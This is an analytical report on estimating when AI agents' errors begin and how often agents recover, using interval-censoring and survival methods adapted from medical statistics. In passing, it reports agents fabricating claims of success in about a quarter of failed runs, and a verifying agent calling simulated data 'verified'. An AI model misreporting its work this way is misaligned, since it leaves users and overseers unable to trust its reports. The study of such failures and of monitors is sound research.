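# Estimating when an AI agent went wrong, and how often it recovers, when its errors are noticed late

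## What does it mean that the start of an agent's error is hidden?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, over repeated turns until it completes a task or stops. On a long task, an agent can go wrong many steps before the agent itself, a test or a human observer notices. The log of the run then usually shows when the error was noticed but not when it began, which makes it hard to estimate how often agents go wrong and how often they recover. Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, because a blood test can show that a patient has caught an infection since the previous test but not on which day. The methods they developed for such data also suit agent logs.

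*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, describes a run in which the delay was unusually long. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program git. At step 2 it tried to find the repository and move into it. The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch, again without any output, and then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to the repository and failed because there was no repository in that folder.

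A step here is one turn of the agent, consisting of its reasoning, one action, and the resulting observation. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic event at a single step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. Questions about duration are easier to answer if an error is treated as a condition that lasts, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) do in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They define an error as a deviation in state and a failure as a violation of what the task required. Such an error has a beginning and sometimes an end. Its onset is the step at which the run first goes wrong, which is step 2 in the git case. It surfaces at the step where it first becomes visible to the agent, a test or an observer, which is step 23 in the same case. The error was hidden for the 21 steps from onset to surfacing.

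Recovery is the agent's return from the error to a correct state. The git run never recovered, but Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, describe a web agent that did. While looking for a flight, the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types the airport code there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's page at step 8 to resume the search. Onset is at step 3, surfacing at step 5, and recovery at step 8.

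Researchers use the word "recovery" in two senses, which matters when comparing their numbers. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the local problem is fixed, whether or not the task succeeds. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite a first mistake. An agent that corrects a wrong form field but still books the wrong flight has recovered only in the first sense. In this report, "recovery" means a return to a correct state unless noted otherwise.

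Human annotators worked out that the git error began at step 2 only afterwards, when they could see the whole run and knew it had failed. Suppose instead we knew only that someone had confirmed all was in order after step 1, and that nobody checked again before the error message at step 23. The error could then have begun at any of the 22 steps from 2 to 23. This onset interval is written (1, 23], where the round bracket excludes step 1, the last verified-good step, and the square bracket includes step 23, because an action that produces an error message may itself be the first thing to go wrong. In general, the interval is (L, R], where L is the last verified-good step and R is the surfacing step.

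### What can serve as a verified-good step

The left end of the interval depends on checks, which are observations that reveal whether the run is on track at a given step. For a coding agent, the obvious check is a passing test. Another is comparing the environment's state with the state it should be in. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, has software that could do this. Before a model continues from a saved point, the software compares recorded tool outputs, database or field values, and hashes (short fingerprints of the state) with the restored copy. It does this to confirm that the state was restored faithfully, even though that state often already contains an error. The same comparison against a state known to be correct would yield a verified-good step.

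Long tasks on a computer's graphical interface rarely come with tests for the intermediate work, so some designers divide them into milestones. In the search procedure of the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a planning agent pairs each subtask with a check on its observable result, and results that pass become checkpoints from which later attempts start. *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for judging such runs, records at which step to verify each milestone and what should have changed. In a photo-taking task, reaching the camera preview would be one milestone and capturing the photo another. A reviewer who confirms the preview at step 12 has moved L up to 12, at least for the preview.

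That qualification matters. If somebody had checked at step 10 of the git run whether the first pages displayed properly, the pages might well have passed, although the run was by then eight steps into its error. A check of the current folder would have exposed the error at once. An analyst who took the passing result as proof that the run was on track would have recorded the interval (10, 23], which does not contain the true onset.

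Software tests have the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developer-written tests as necessary but insufficient. A correct code change must pass them, but a wrong one may pass too, either because no test runs the affected code or because the tests accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured this weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with test suites. An adversarial auditor wrote new tests for code changes that had passed every existing one, and a new test counted only if the agent's change failed it and the reference solution passed. The audit overturned 26.8% of the changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a claim of verification should state what was checked and where. For the onset interval, this means recording the property checked next to every L.

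### Censoring and hazard

Statisticians call an event's time "censored" when they know only a range in which it falls. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* (Habib, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three forms of censoring in a study of how long the virus remains in survivors' semen. Each form has a counterpart among AI agents.

Under right censoring, the event has not happened by the time observation ends. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents until they make a claim that ends the episode. A run that reaches the 20-step limit without such a claim is right-censored at step 20, because any claim would have come later. Under left censoring, the event has already happened by the first check. If nobody checks a run before step 10 and the check at step 10 fails, the onset lies in steps 1 to 10. Under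 interval censoring, the event happens between two checks, as in the git case, where the interval is (1, 23]. Interval censoring is also usual in HIV research. *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* explains that infection occurs at some point between a person's latest negative test and earliest positive one.

Habib and colleagues note that left and right censoring are special cases of interval censoring, so the same two endpoints, L and R, can describe all three. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) defines them this way: L = 0 with a finite R is left censoring, L above zero with an infinite R is right censoring, and L above zero with a finite R is interval censoring. An agent's time, unlike a patient's, comes in whole steps, so if R = L + 1, an onset in (L, R] must be at step R. A reliable check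 after every step would therefore locate the onset exactly in every run.

Recoveries can also be censored. Of the 1,403 errors that Duan and colleagues annotated, 725 ended in recovery within the recorded run and 678 did not. If a step limit cut the run short, the recovery time is right-censored. If the run had already failed beyond repair, the agent could not have recovered later, so the error should be treated differently from a censored one.

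Rates come in through the hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given step, given that it has not happened before. If T is the step of onset, the hazard at step t is

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

If 1,000 runs start on track and 30 go wrong at step 1, the hazard at that step, h(1), is 3%. Only the remaining 970 runs can go wrong for the first time at step 2, so 29 first errors there again give a hazard of about 3%, even though the count has dropped. The chance that a run gets through N steps without an error is the product of its chances of getting past each step, (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N)). With a constant hazard of 3%, that chance falls to about one half after 23 steps.

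The recovery rate is also a hazard, the chance per step that an agent now in error returns to a correct state. When this rate is constant, we can estimate it by dividing the number of recoveries by the number of steps that agents spent in error. But when the start of an error is hidden, we can't count the steps the agent spent in it.

### On track, in error, failed

A run can be in one of three states: on track, in error or failed. It starts on track and moves to "in error" at onset. From there it can recover and return to "on track", or it can move to "failed", which is permanent. A run can enter error and recover several times. Wang and colleagues call these states clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed, and use a matrix to give the probability of moving between them at each step. Statisticians call any scheme of this kind a multi-state model.

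The list of moves deliberately omits surfacing, because it changes only what the observer knows. The git run was already in error when the error message appeared at step 23, and it was still in error afterwards. Noticing an error also doesn't repair it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six computer-use agents take over states from their own earlier failures, without a warning. Most of the runs in which the agent recognised the inherited error still failed, with the agent either leaving the damaged state as it was or repairing only some of the consequences. An agent can also recover without visibly recognising its error. In the data of Duan and colleagues, 172 of the 725 recoveries had no identifiable point of recognition. They give the hypothetical example of an agent that keeps switching pointlessly between two product pages and then picks the right product without ever remarking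 on the detour.

Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on the setting. In a study of agents making production decisions, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step never recovered after an error. The three-state scheme can represent this with a recovery rate of zero, but it would be a mistake to assume in advance that every kind of agent recovers.

When agents do recover from errors, their recovery rate largely determines how long a run can last. Wang and colleagues point out that, without recovery, an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. They then apply the three-state model with made-up but moderate values, a 3% chance per step of falling into error and a 5% chance per step that an existing error becomes a failure. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs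 have avoided failure after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% have. In the second case, an error has a five in six chance of ending in recovery rather than failure (0.25 against 0.05).

These figures are calculated, but results from real runs point the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of the successful runs they collected, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In a closer reading of 36 terminal tasks, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that the agent had made and then repaired an error in 39% to 44% of successes, depending on how it had been trained. Rahman and colleagues report a recovery rate of only 30.5%, but that is the share of runs with a mistake that went on to solve the task, whereas the 71% is the share of successful runs that included an error.

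Agents also finish the task more often when they make local repairs, but only if they repair every error. Among the 727 runs with errors that Duan and colleagues examined, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from some. One unrepaired error seems to be enough to make failure likely. Part of the gap may arise because agents both repair more errors and finish more often on easier tasks, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

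### Three substitutes for the unknown onset

Much standard software for survival analysis expects a single time for each event, so an analyst who has only an interval will be tempted to pick one. Three choices are common. One is the early end of the interval, which is the last step verified as good, although the error can have begun no earlier than the next step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a similar approach for repair. It predicts a run of consecutive steps likely to contain the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, and restarts the agent from the first of them.

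Another option is the midpoint, which *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* calls the most popular in its field. The last option is the surfacing step itself, which is equivalent to dating an illness from the visit when a doctor diagnoses it. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections* lists the midpoint and the end of the interval as the two popular options, and *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* (2025) says they are appealing because they need only simple preprocessing of the data.

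For the git run, whose interval is (1, 23], the three substitutes are steps 1, 12 and 23. They imply that the agent had been in error for 22, 11 or 0 steps, respectively, when the message appeared.

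## How late do agents' errors surface, and how well is their start known?

The choice between the three substitutes would hardly matter if most errors surfaced within a step or two of starting. In 2026, several research groups went through agent logs step by step and marked where errors began. Some also marked when the errors surfaced and whether the agent recovered. Typical delays range from one step to most of the run, and the share of errors that agents repaired ranges from none to about half. Much of this variation comes from which errors each group counted.

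### Delays in runs that failed

Zhao and colleagues, who reported the git run, give the fullest timeline. They collected 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks with tests that grade only the end result. The agents combined seven language models with three scaffolds, the programs that pass a model its context and execute its commands. After filtering, 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks remained, of which 1,184 had failed.

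Annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The first is the decisive error, which they picked in hindsight and may not be the agent's first error. The second is lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered correctly. They also marked the first visible sign of the error, which can come before or after lock-in. In the git run, these are steps 2, 6 and 23.

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Lock-in came at a median of about step 12, and the first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically went wrong about a quarter of the way through.

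Zhao and colleagues also calculated the delay for each run separately, and its median is one step. There was no delay in 39% of the runs, while in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps. The difference between the medians at steps 7 and 12 is five steps, which overstates how long agents usually had to save the run.

Three invented runs show how both figures can be right. Suppose the decisive errors come at steps 1, 7 and 20, and lock-in comes at steps 12, 8 and 20. The medians are 7 and 12, five steps apart, but the gaps within the runs are 11, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1. For the same reason, medians of 7 and 16 do not mean that a typical error stayed hidden for nine steps. The median delay could be shorter or longer.

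Another problem with the median of 16 is that it covers only the 72% of failed runs in which an error signal appeared. In the other 28%, the first evidence of trouble was presumably the test suite at the end. Counting the end of the run as the surfacing step for those runs would probably make the median later.

The timeline also leaves out every error that an agent repaired in a successful run, because the annotators marked these three times only in failed runs. Lock-in depends on where the log stops. An agent that ran out of steps might have fixed its error with a few more, so Zhao and colleagues call such errors only "empirically" unrecoverable. They also had to drop 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, which they acknowledge may bias the results.

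Wang and colleagues measured the delay directly in each of 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents shared a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which people had already labelled the decisive step. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom as the step at which the system gave its failing output as final or the run ended.

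In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run's length. The mean distance was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. Much of this spread reflects differences in run length. The median distance was 18 steps for Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs web, file and coding agents, and 5 steps for CaptainAgent teams, whose runs were much shorter.

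These are true medians of individual delays, but each delay is measured up to the symptom, which appears late. Evidence of the error has often been visible for a while before a system gives its wrong answer. In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message logged before the symptom contradicted the error, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

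The surfacing step therefore depends on who is looking. A careful reader of the log might notice the error at the first contradicting observation, a user might notice it only in the final answer, and an agent might never notice it. An earlier surfacing step is better for an onset interval because it lowers R. But in 32 of the 68 runs, the contradicting evidence was already in the log when the fault entered, so an analyst who took R from that evidence would get an interval that ends before the error begins.

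### What agents and monitors notice

The lag might shrink if a second model watched the agent as it worked. To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run, but not its outcome, and asked whether the run had already locked in. They used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Its alarms also usually came too late to help. The median lead time before lock-in was zero steps, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point.

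Knowing the requirements helped most in catching errors that look like normal work. The share caught rose from 3% to 22% for requirements the agent had ignored, but only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment, which tend to show in the agent's behaviour anyway.

When estimating onset, an analyst can use the step where the monitor raises an alarm as the surfacing step, because an alarm is fairly good evidence that an error has begun. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that all is well, since the monitor raised none in more than 70% of the cases where the run was already lost. A step without an alarm therefore shouldn't count as verified good.

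Agents also often miss their own errors. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs on software repositories, terminal tasks and bioinformatics analyses, and released some of them as the TRAVERSE benchmark. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then checked whether the agent's later reasoning acknowledged it. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

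The end of a log often shows no sign of an error either. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct. An agent's own report of success isn't reliable evidence, since Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of the failed runs they studied.

It is less clear how much noticing a mistake helps. Rahman and colleagues compared runs in which the agent noticed its first mistake with runs in which it did not. In software tasks, agents solved 76% of the tasks either way. In terminal tasks, they solved 18% after noticing and 16% otherwise. Pooling all the runs misleadingly makes noticing look harmful, because agents notice more of their mistakes in terminal tasks, where they seldom succeed.

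Zhao and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Responding to a signal is more than acknowledging a mistake, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also favours successful runs. Recovery never becomes impossible in a successful run, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while in a failed run only responses before that point count.

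A model is better at predicting whether an agent will recover from an error when given the step where the error began. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that makes this estimate from the onset step and up to five steps of context ending there. For errors from which agents did not recover, it was right 59% to 75% of the time, depending on which model the agent ran on. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Zhao and colleagues' monitor, which had a different task. However, that monitor had to detect whether anything had gone wrong, as anyone watching a live run must.

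### Why some studies find quick recovery

Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered from 52% of the errors in ReInBench, their dataset of 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it usually did so about one step after the error began.

Rahman and colleagues count a recovery in only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake. Wang and colleagues found 34 runs in which the agent responded to trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A recovery rate from one of these studies could be badly wrong for another's runs.

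The most important difference between the studies is which errors they counted. Duan and colleagues marked every local error, down to a click on the wrong field, in both successful and failed runs. Most slips of that kind are easy to see and fix. Zhao and colleagues, for their timeline, and Wang and colleagues, for their episodes, started from failures and worked back to an error that caused them. The agent did not fully repair such an error, or it would not have caused the failure. The finding that no response removed these errors therefore follows largely from the choice of runs and is weak evidence of how often agents repair errors in general.

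The definition of recovery matters almost as much, because Duan and colleagues count local repairs while Rahman and colleagues count solved tasks. In ReInBench, 40% of the runs in which agents repaired every error still failed, so they would count as unrecovered under Rahman and colleagues' definition. Agents succeeded in 20.6% of the runs in which they repaired nothing, and the same definition would count those runs as recovered.

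Recovery also depends on the kind of task and the model. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved 72% of software tasks despite a first mistake but only 19% of terminal tasks. They attribute the gap to feedback, since software tests expose the error and confirm the fix. Their overall figure of 30.5% is low partly because most of their runs were on terminal tasks. In ReInBench, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The desktop recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

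The short recovery times in ReInBench cover only errors from which agents recovered. Duan and colleagues calculated the medians of two and three steps from 666 recoveries with a clear beginning and end, the longest of which took 78 steps. Leaving out the errors from which agents never recovered makes recovery look faster than it is. Similarly, the figure of one step to recognition comes from 553 recovered errors with a visible point of recognition, so it doesn't measure how long the other errors went unnoticed.

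Rahman and colleagues' annotations mark every step of the software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect. In terminal runs, 5.3% of the steps that follow a correct step are wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that follow a wrong step. In software runs, the figures are 3.0% and 40.4%. The terminal figures should not be read directly as an onset hazard of about 5% and a recovery rate of about 42% per step.

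That recovery rate cannot be right if it is meant to measure whether the run is still in error. At 42% per step, only about 7% of errors would last more than five steps, yet 81% of the terminal runs with a first mistake ended in failure. The labels record whether the agent's latest decision was wrong, not whether damage from an earlier decision remains. For example, an agent that writes a good web page in the wrong folder may be taking a correct step while the run remains in error.

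### Where an error begins depends on the definition

Even with the whole log and plenty of time, annotators need a rule for where an error starts. Rahman and colleagues mark the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, while Zhao and colleagues judge in hindsight. In the git run, the hindsight rule puts the onset at step 2, where the move into the repository failed silently. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, an annotator could argue that the move was a reasonable attempt and that the first mistake was carrying on at step 6 without checking the folder.

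Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, instead define the decisive error as the earliest step at which a different action would have turned failure into success, with everything before it unchanged. They used this definition to label 102 failed runs of coding agents. Taken literally, it could pick out a step with no mistake, since a lucky choice at step 1 might also have led to success. Their guidelines therefore require that the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not merely considered one.

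Annotators also tested 30 of the labels by replacing the marked step with a corrected version, without looking at the reference solution, and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the agent could still have saved the run at that step, but weaker evidence that the error began there, because a corrected plan at step 10 can also override a false assumption from step 4. Re-runs with the mistake left in place would show how many of the 30 might have succeeded by chance.

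In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one Who&When run they describe, this rule gives a different answer from the existing label. The label marks a failure by the web-browsing agent, but the orchestrator got around it by switching to the file-handling agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. An analyst who used the original label as the onset would have merged two separate errors and missed the recovery between them.

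Wang and colleagues compared the origins they identified with the human-labelled decisive steps in Who&When. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the labelled step. In most of the runs where it came later, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it, as in the example from Barke and colleagues, and a different error caused the failure.

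These origins are only estimates, however. Claude, a language model, annotated them by following a written protocol, with a fresh instance for each run. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how well Claude agrees with human annotators using the same protocol. The main outside check is a comparison with the human labels, which match Claude's origins to within one step in 59% of the runs. Agreement falls to 45% in the long Magentic-One runs, where an exact origin would be most useful.

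| Study | What marks the onset | What counts as recovery | Agreement between human annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determined the failure, chosen in hindsight | Return to a successful path | At least 0.94 (weighted) |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure | Removal of the wrong state | None available; a model annotated |
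| Rahman and colleagues | The earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence at the time | Success at the whole task | 0.73 |
| Duan and colleagues | The first occurrence of each local error | A state in which the error or its obstacle is gone | Final labels by consensus |
| Wang, Xie and Huo | The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Not measured | 0.78 |
| Barke and colleagues | The earliest failure from which the agent did not recover | Used only to choose the onset | 0.89 |

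Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Rahman and colleagues' kappa of 0.73 for the location of the first mistake is usually considered substantial, but the two annotators still chose different steps in many runs. A third annotator settled most of these cases, and the team discarded the rest. The published labels therefore exclude some of the runs whose first mistake was hardest to locate.

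Zhao and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.94, but it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so two annotators who chose steps 7 and 8 would count as almost agreeing. Both annotators had also read the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6 before they settled on their labels, which may have made their answers more similar. An onset interval has to be given in steps, and no kappa, weighted or not, can be converted into a number of steps.

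Some runs may not have a single onset. Rahman and colleagues found no identifiable first mistake in 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures in their data, and write that these failures built up gradually. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Barke and colleagues marked 295 separate failures in 44 Magentic-One runs.

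Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. If no agent had made an irreparable error before the filter stopped the orchestrator, it would make more sense to treat the run as right-censored than to search it for a decisive error.

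In TRAVERSE's failed terminal runs, the median first mistake comes at step 7, the same as Zhao and colleagues' median for the decisive error. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because both groups took many of their terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. The median also varies with the task, from between steps 2 and 3 in TRAVERSE's much shorter bioinformatics runs to step 14 in its software runs.

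### Automatic labels tend to be late

Careful annotation by hand took Barke and colleagues' annotators 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Anyone who wants onsets for thousands of runs will probably ask a language model to find them, and these models' mistakes are unevenly spread around the true step.

Wang, Xie and Huo built such a tool, also called TrajAudit. It hides most of the bulky tool output in a log, makes a first guess from the failed test, and then lets a model open any hidden part. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact step that annotators marked in 52.0% of runs, and came within three steps in 65.7%. The best competing methods found the exact step in 30.4%.

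Of the tool's misplaced labels, 81% fell after the step the annotators had chosen, by an average of 14.5 steps. The runs averaged about 52 steps, so the average delay was more than a quarter of the average run's length.

Wang, Xie and Huo give two reasons why the tool can place an error's start too late, closer to when the error surfaces. An agent may commit to a wrong idea while planning, before it has changed any code, and the tool then tends to pick the later step where the plan first shows in an action. In other runs, the mistake is in the code from early on, but its effects build up unnoticed, and the tool picks the step where they are most obvious.

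The tool was worst at finding early errors. When the annotated error lay in the first fifth of a run, the tool found it in only 19% to 26% of cases, depending on the model it used, compared with 54% to 57% for errors in the middle of a run. An error in the middle is easier to find because it has correct steps before it and wrong steps after it, while an early error has almost nothing before it to compare with. Yet Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that the errors that make a run fail tend to start early.

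Other tools have similar trouble. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the orchestrator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF file, when it had not. Their tool, AGENTRX, instead focused on a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. On the Magentic-One runs, a plain GPT-5 judge was off by 22.5 steps on average. With the extra evidence that AGENTRX collects, the average fell to 12.4 steps, but the share of exact hits rose only from about 33% to 36%.

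Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in the failed TRAVERSE runs. The best of them found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of each kind of run, with an average error of just under seven steps. These figures show how far off the models were but not whether they were too early or too late, so the evidence that labels tend to be too late comes mainly from the coding runs in *TrajAudit*.

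Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, found the exact first mistake in 24.6% of the terminal runs. It also wrote the draft annotations for Zhao and colleagues, so the human annotators who checked and finalised every label may have had to correct a lot. The result does not show that the final onsets are wrong, both because of this checking and because the decisive error is a different target from the first mistake.

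A late label makes the error seem shorter than it was, so dividing recoveries by steps in error gives a recovery rate that is too high. Averaging over more runs does not help when most of the labelling mistakes are in the same direction. Human labels may have a milder version of this problem, since Wang and colleagues' annotation placed the origin before the human-labelled step more than three times as often as after it. Some of that gap comes from the difference in definitions, but we can't tell how much without a verified onset.

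For these reasons, it is often better to treat even a labelled onset as an interval. Suppose a check of the relevant property passed at step 4, an error message appeared at step 23, and two annotators placed the onset at steps 9 and 12. The adjudicated label might be 12, but the analyst could instead record (8, 12], which covers both choices, and repeat the analysis with (4, 23] to see whether the result depends on trusting the annotators. The wider interval is safer because two annotators can share a misreading, and it relies only on the check and the error message.

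When the onset is labelled automatically, the interval around it should extend further back than forward. The analyst can use runs that people have also labelled to estimate how much further. A fixed margin of three steps each way would be too narrow for the tools above, since even TrajAudit's label was more than three steps from the annotated one in about a third of runs. Prediction sets can give such margins a statistical basis, and re-running the agent from corrected steps can narrow them, but some uncertainty about the onset will usually remain.

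## How can the timing of error onset be estimated from intervals alone?

Ordinary survival methods would be enough if every log showed the step where the error began. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the event is a claim the agent makes openly, so the analysis can mark each step 0 or 1 for whether the event occurred and estimate the hazard by regression. When the onset is hidden, we can't mark the steps between the last one verified as good and the one where the error surfaced. We can still estimate the distribution of onsets by finding the one that makes the observed intervals most probable.

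Let F(t) be the probability that a run has gone wrong for the first time by step t. A run with the interval (L, R] went wrong after step L and no later than step R, which has probability F(R) − F(L). The git run, for example, contributes F(23) − F(1). A run in which no check ever found an error contributes 1 − F(L), where L is the last step that a check verified, even if the log goes on for longer. If the runs are independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these terms:

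likelihood = [F(R₁) − F(L₁)] × [F(R₂) − F(L₂)] × … × [F(Rₙ) − F(Lₙ)],

with F(R) = 1 for runs without an observed error. Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, uses the same terms for simulated patients. Estimators based on this likelihood differ in which curves F they allow.

The formula uses only two checks per run, the last that passed and the first that failed. *Exact and Asymptotic Weighted Logrank Tests for Interval Censored Data* (Fay and Shaw, 2010) describes the same practice for diseases such as HIV, which patients do not clear without treatment. But an agent may recover on its own, so a passing check at step 10 shows only that the run was on track at step 10. Reading it as "no error so far" assumes that the agent had not already erred and recovered. Multi-state models with recovery can avoid this assumption.

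### Turnbull's estimator

The most flexible choice is to allow any curve F that never decreases. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, showed how to find the best such curve. One of his examples is an event known only to have happened between two periodic inspections. For example, suppose four runs have the onset intervals (0, 4], (2, 6], (5, 8] and (5, 8].

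We first need to know which steps can have any probability. Putting some on step 7 would help to explain the third and fourth runs. But step 6 is in both of their intervals and also in the second run's, so moving that probability to step 6 makes the second run more likely without making any other run less likely. Step 7 therefore gets none, and the same reasoning rules out steps 1, 2, 5 and 8. This leaves steps 3–4 and step 6, which statisticians call the innermost intervals, written here as (2, 4] and (5, 6].

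In a larger data set, we can find them by sorting all the endpoints and picking out each left endpoint followed directly by a right one. Because steps are whole numbers, endpoints can tie, and the order of tied endpoints matters. An interval that ends at step 4 and another that starts after step 4 share no step, so the right endpoint must come first in the sorted list. *Weighted Logrank Tests and NPMLE for Interval Censored Data* (Fay, 2021) documents an R package that excludes L and includes R by default, which suits agent logs.

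Next, we divide the runs between steps 3–4 and step 6, starting with a probability of 0.5 on each. The first run can only have gone wrong at steps 3–4, so we assign all its weight there, and we assign all the weight of the third and fourth runs to step 6. The second run could have gone wrong in either place, so we split its weight in proportion to the current probabilities, half and half. Steps 3–4 now hold 1.5 of the four runs, so their new probability is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

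We then repeat the sharing with the new figures. We assign 0.375 of the second run's weight to steps 3–4, so their probability becomes 1.375/4, or 0.344. The next round gives 0.336, and the sequence settles at 1/3, with 2/3 on step 6. Turnbull called such an estimate self-consistent, because another round of sharing leaves it unchanged, and he proved that it also maximises the likelihood.

A run without an error can be handled the same way. If a fifth run passed a check at step 8 and nobody checked it again, its interval would be everything after step 8. The estimate would assign a probability of 1/5 to that interval and scale the other two probabilities down to 4/15 and 8/15.

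The sharing procedure usually converges quickly, but Turnbull gives a four-observation example in which it is slow. The correct probability of the middle interval is zero, but the estimate after k rounds is 1/(3 + k). A rule that stops when no probability changes by more than 0.0001 in a round would end after about 100 rounds, when the estimate for that interval is still about 1%.

*From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) gives a better test for whether the procedure has finished. For each innermost interval, we take every run that could have gone wrong there, divide 1 by the probability the current estimate gives to that run's whole interval, and add the results. The estimate maximizes the likelihood only if no total exceeds the number of runs. At the starting values of the four-run example, the totals are 3 for steps 3–4 and 5 for step 6, so step 6 should get more probability. With probabilities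 of 1/3 and 2/3, both totals are 4.

### Comparison with midpoints and surfacing steps

An analyst would date the four onsets at steps 2, 4, 6.5 and 6.5 using midpoints, but at 4, 6, 8 and 8 using surfacing steps. The resulting curves differ a lot even in this small example.

| Probability that the error has begun by | Turnbull | Midpoints | Surfacing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
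| Step 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Step 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An error can't surface before it begins, so the curve from surfacing steps shows errors starting either on time or too late. The Turnbull curve's value of 1 at step 6 means only that these four intervals can be explained without errors starting at step 7 or 8. Such errors are still possible, and there are too few runs to take the value literally.

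According to *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring*, using interval midpoints as onset times can bias a survival curve, especially early on, but doesn't bias the share of patients with a recurrence by the end of the trial, as long as the censoring is independent. For agents, the equivalent is the share of runs that ever go wrong, which doesn't depend on where in its interval each onset falls.

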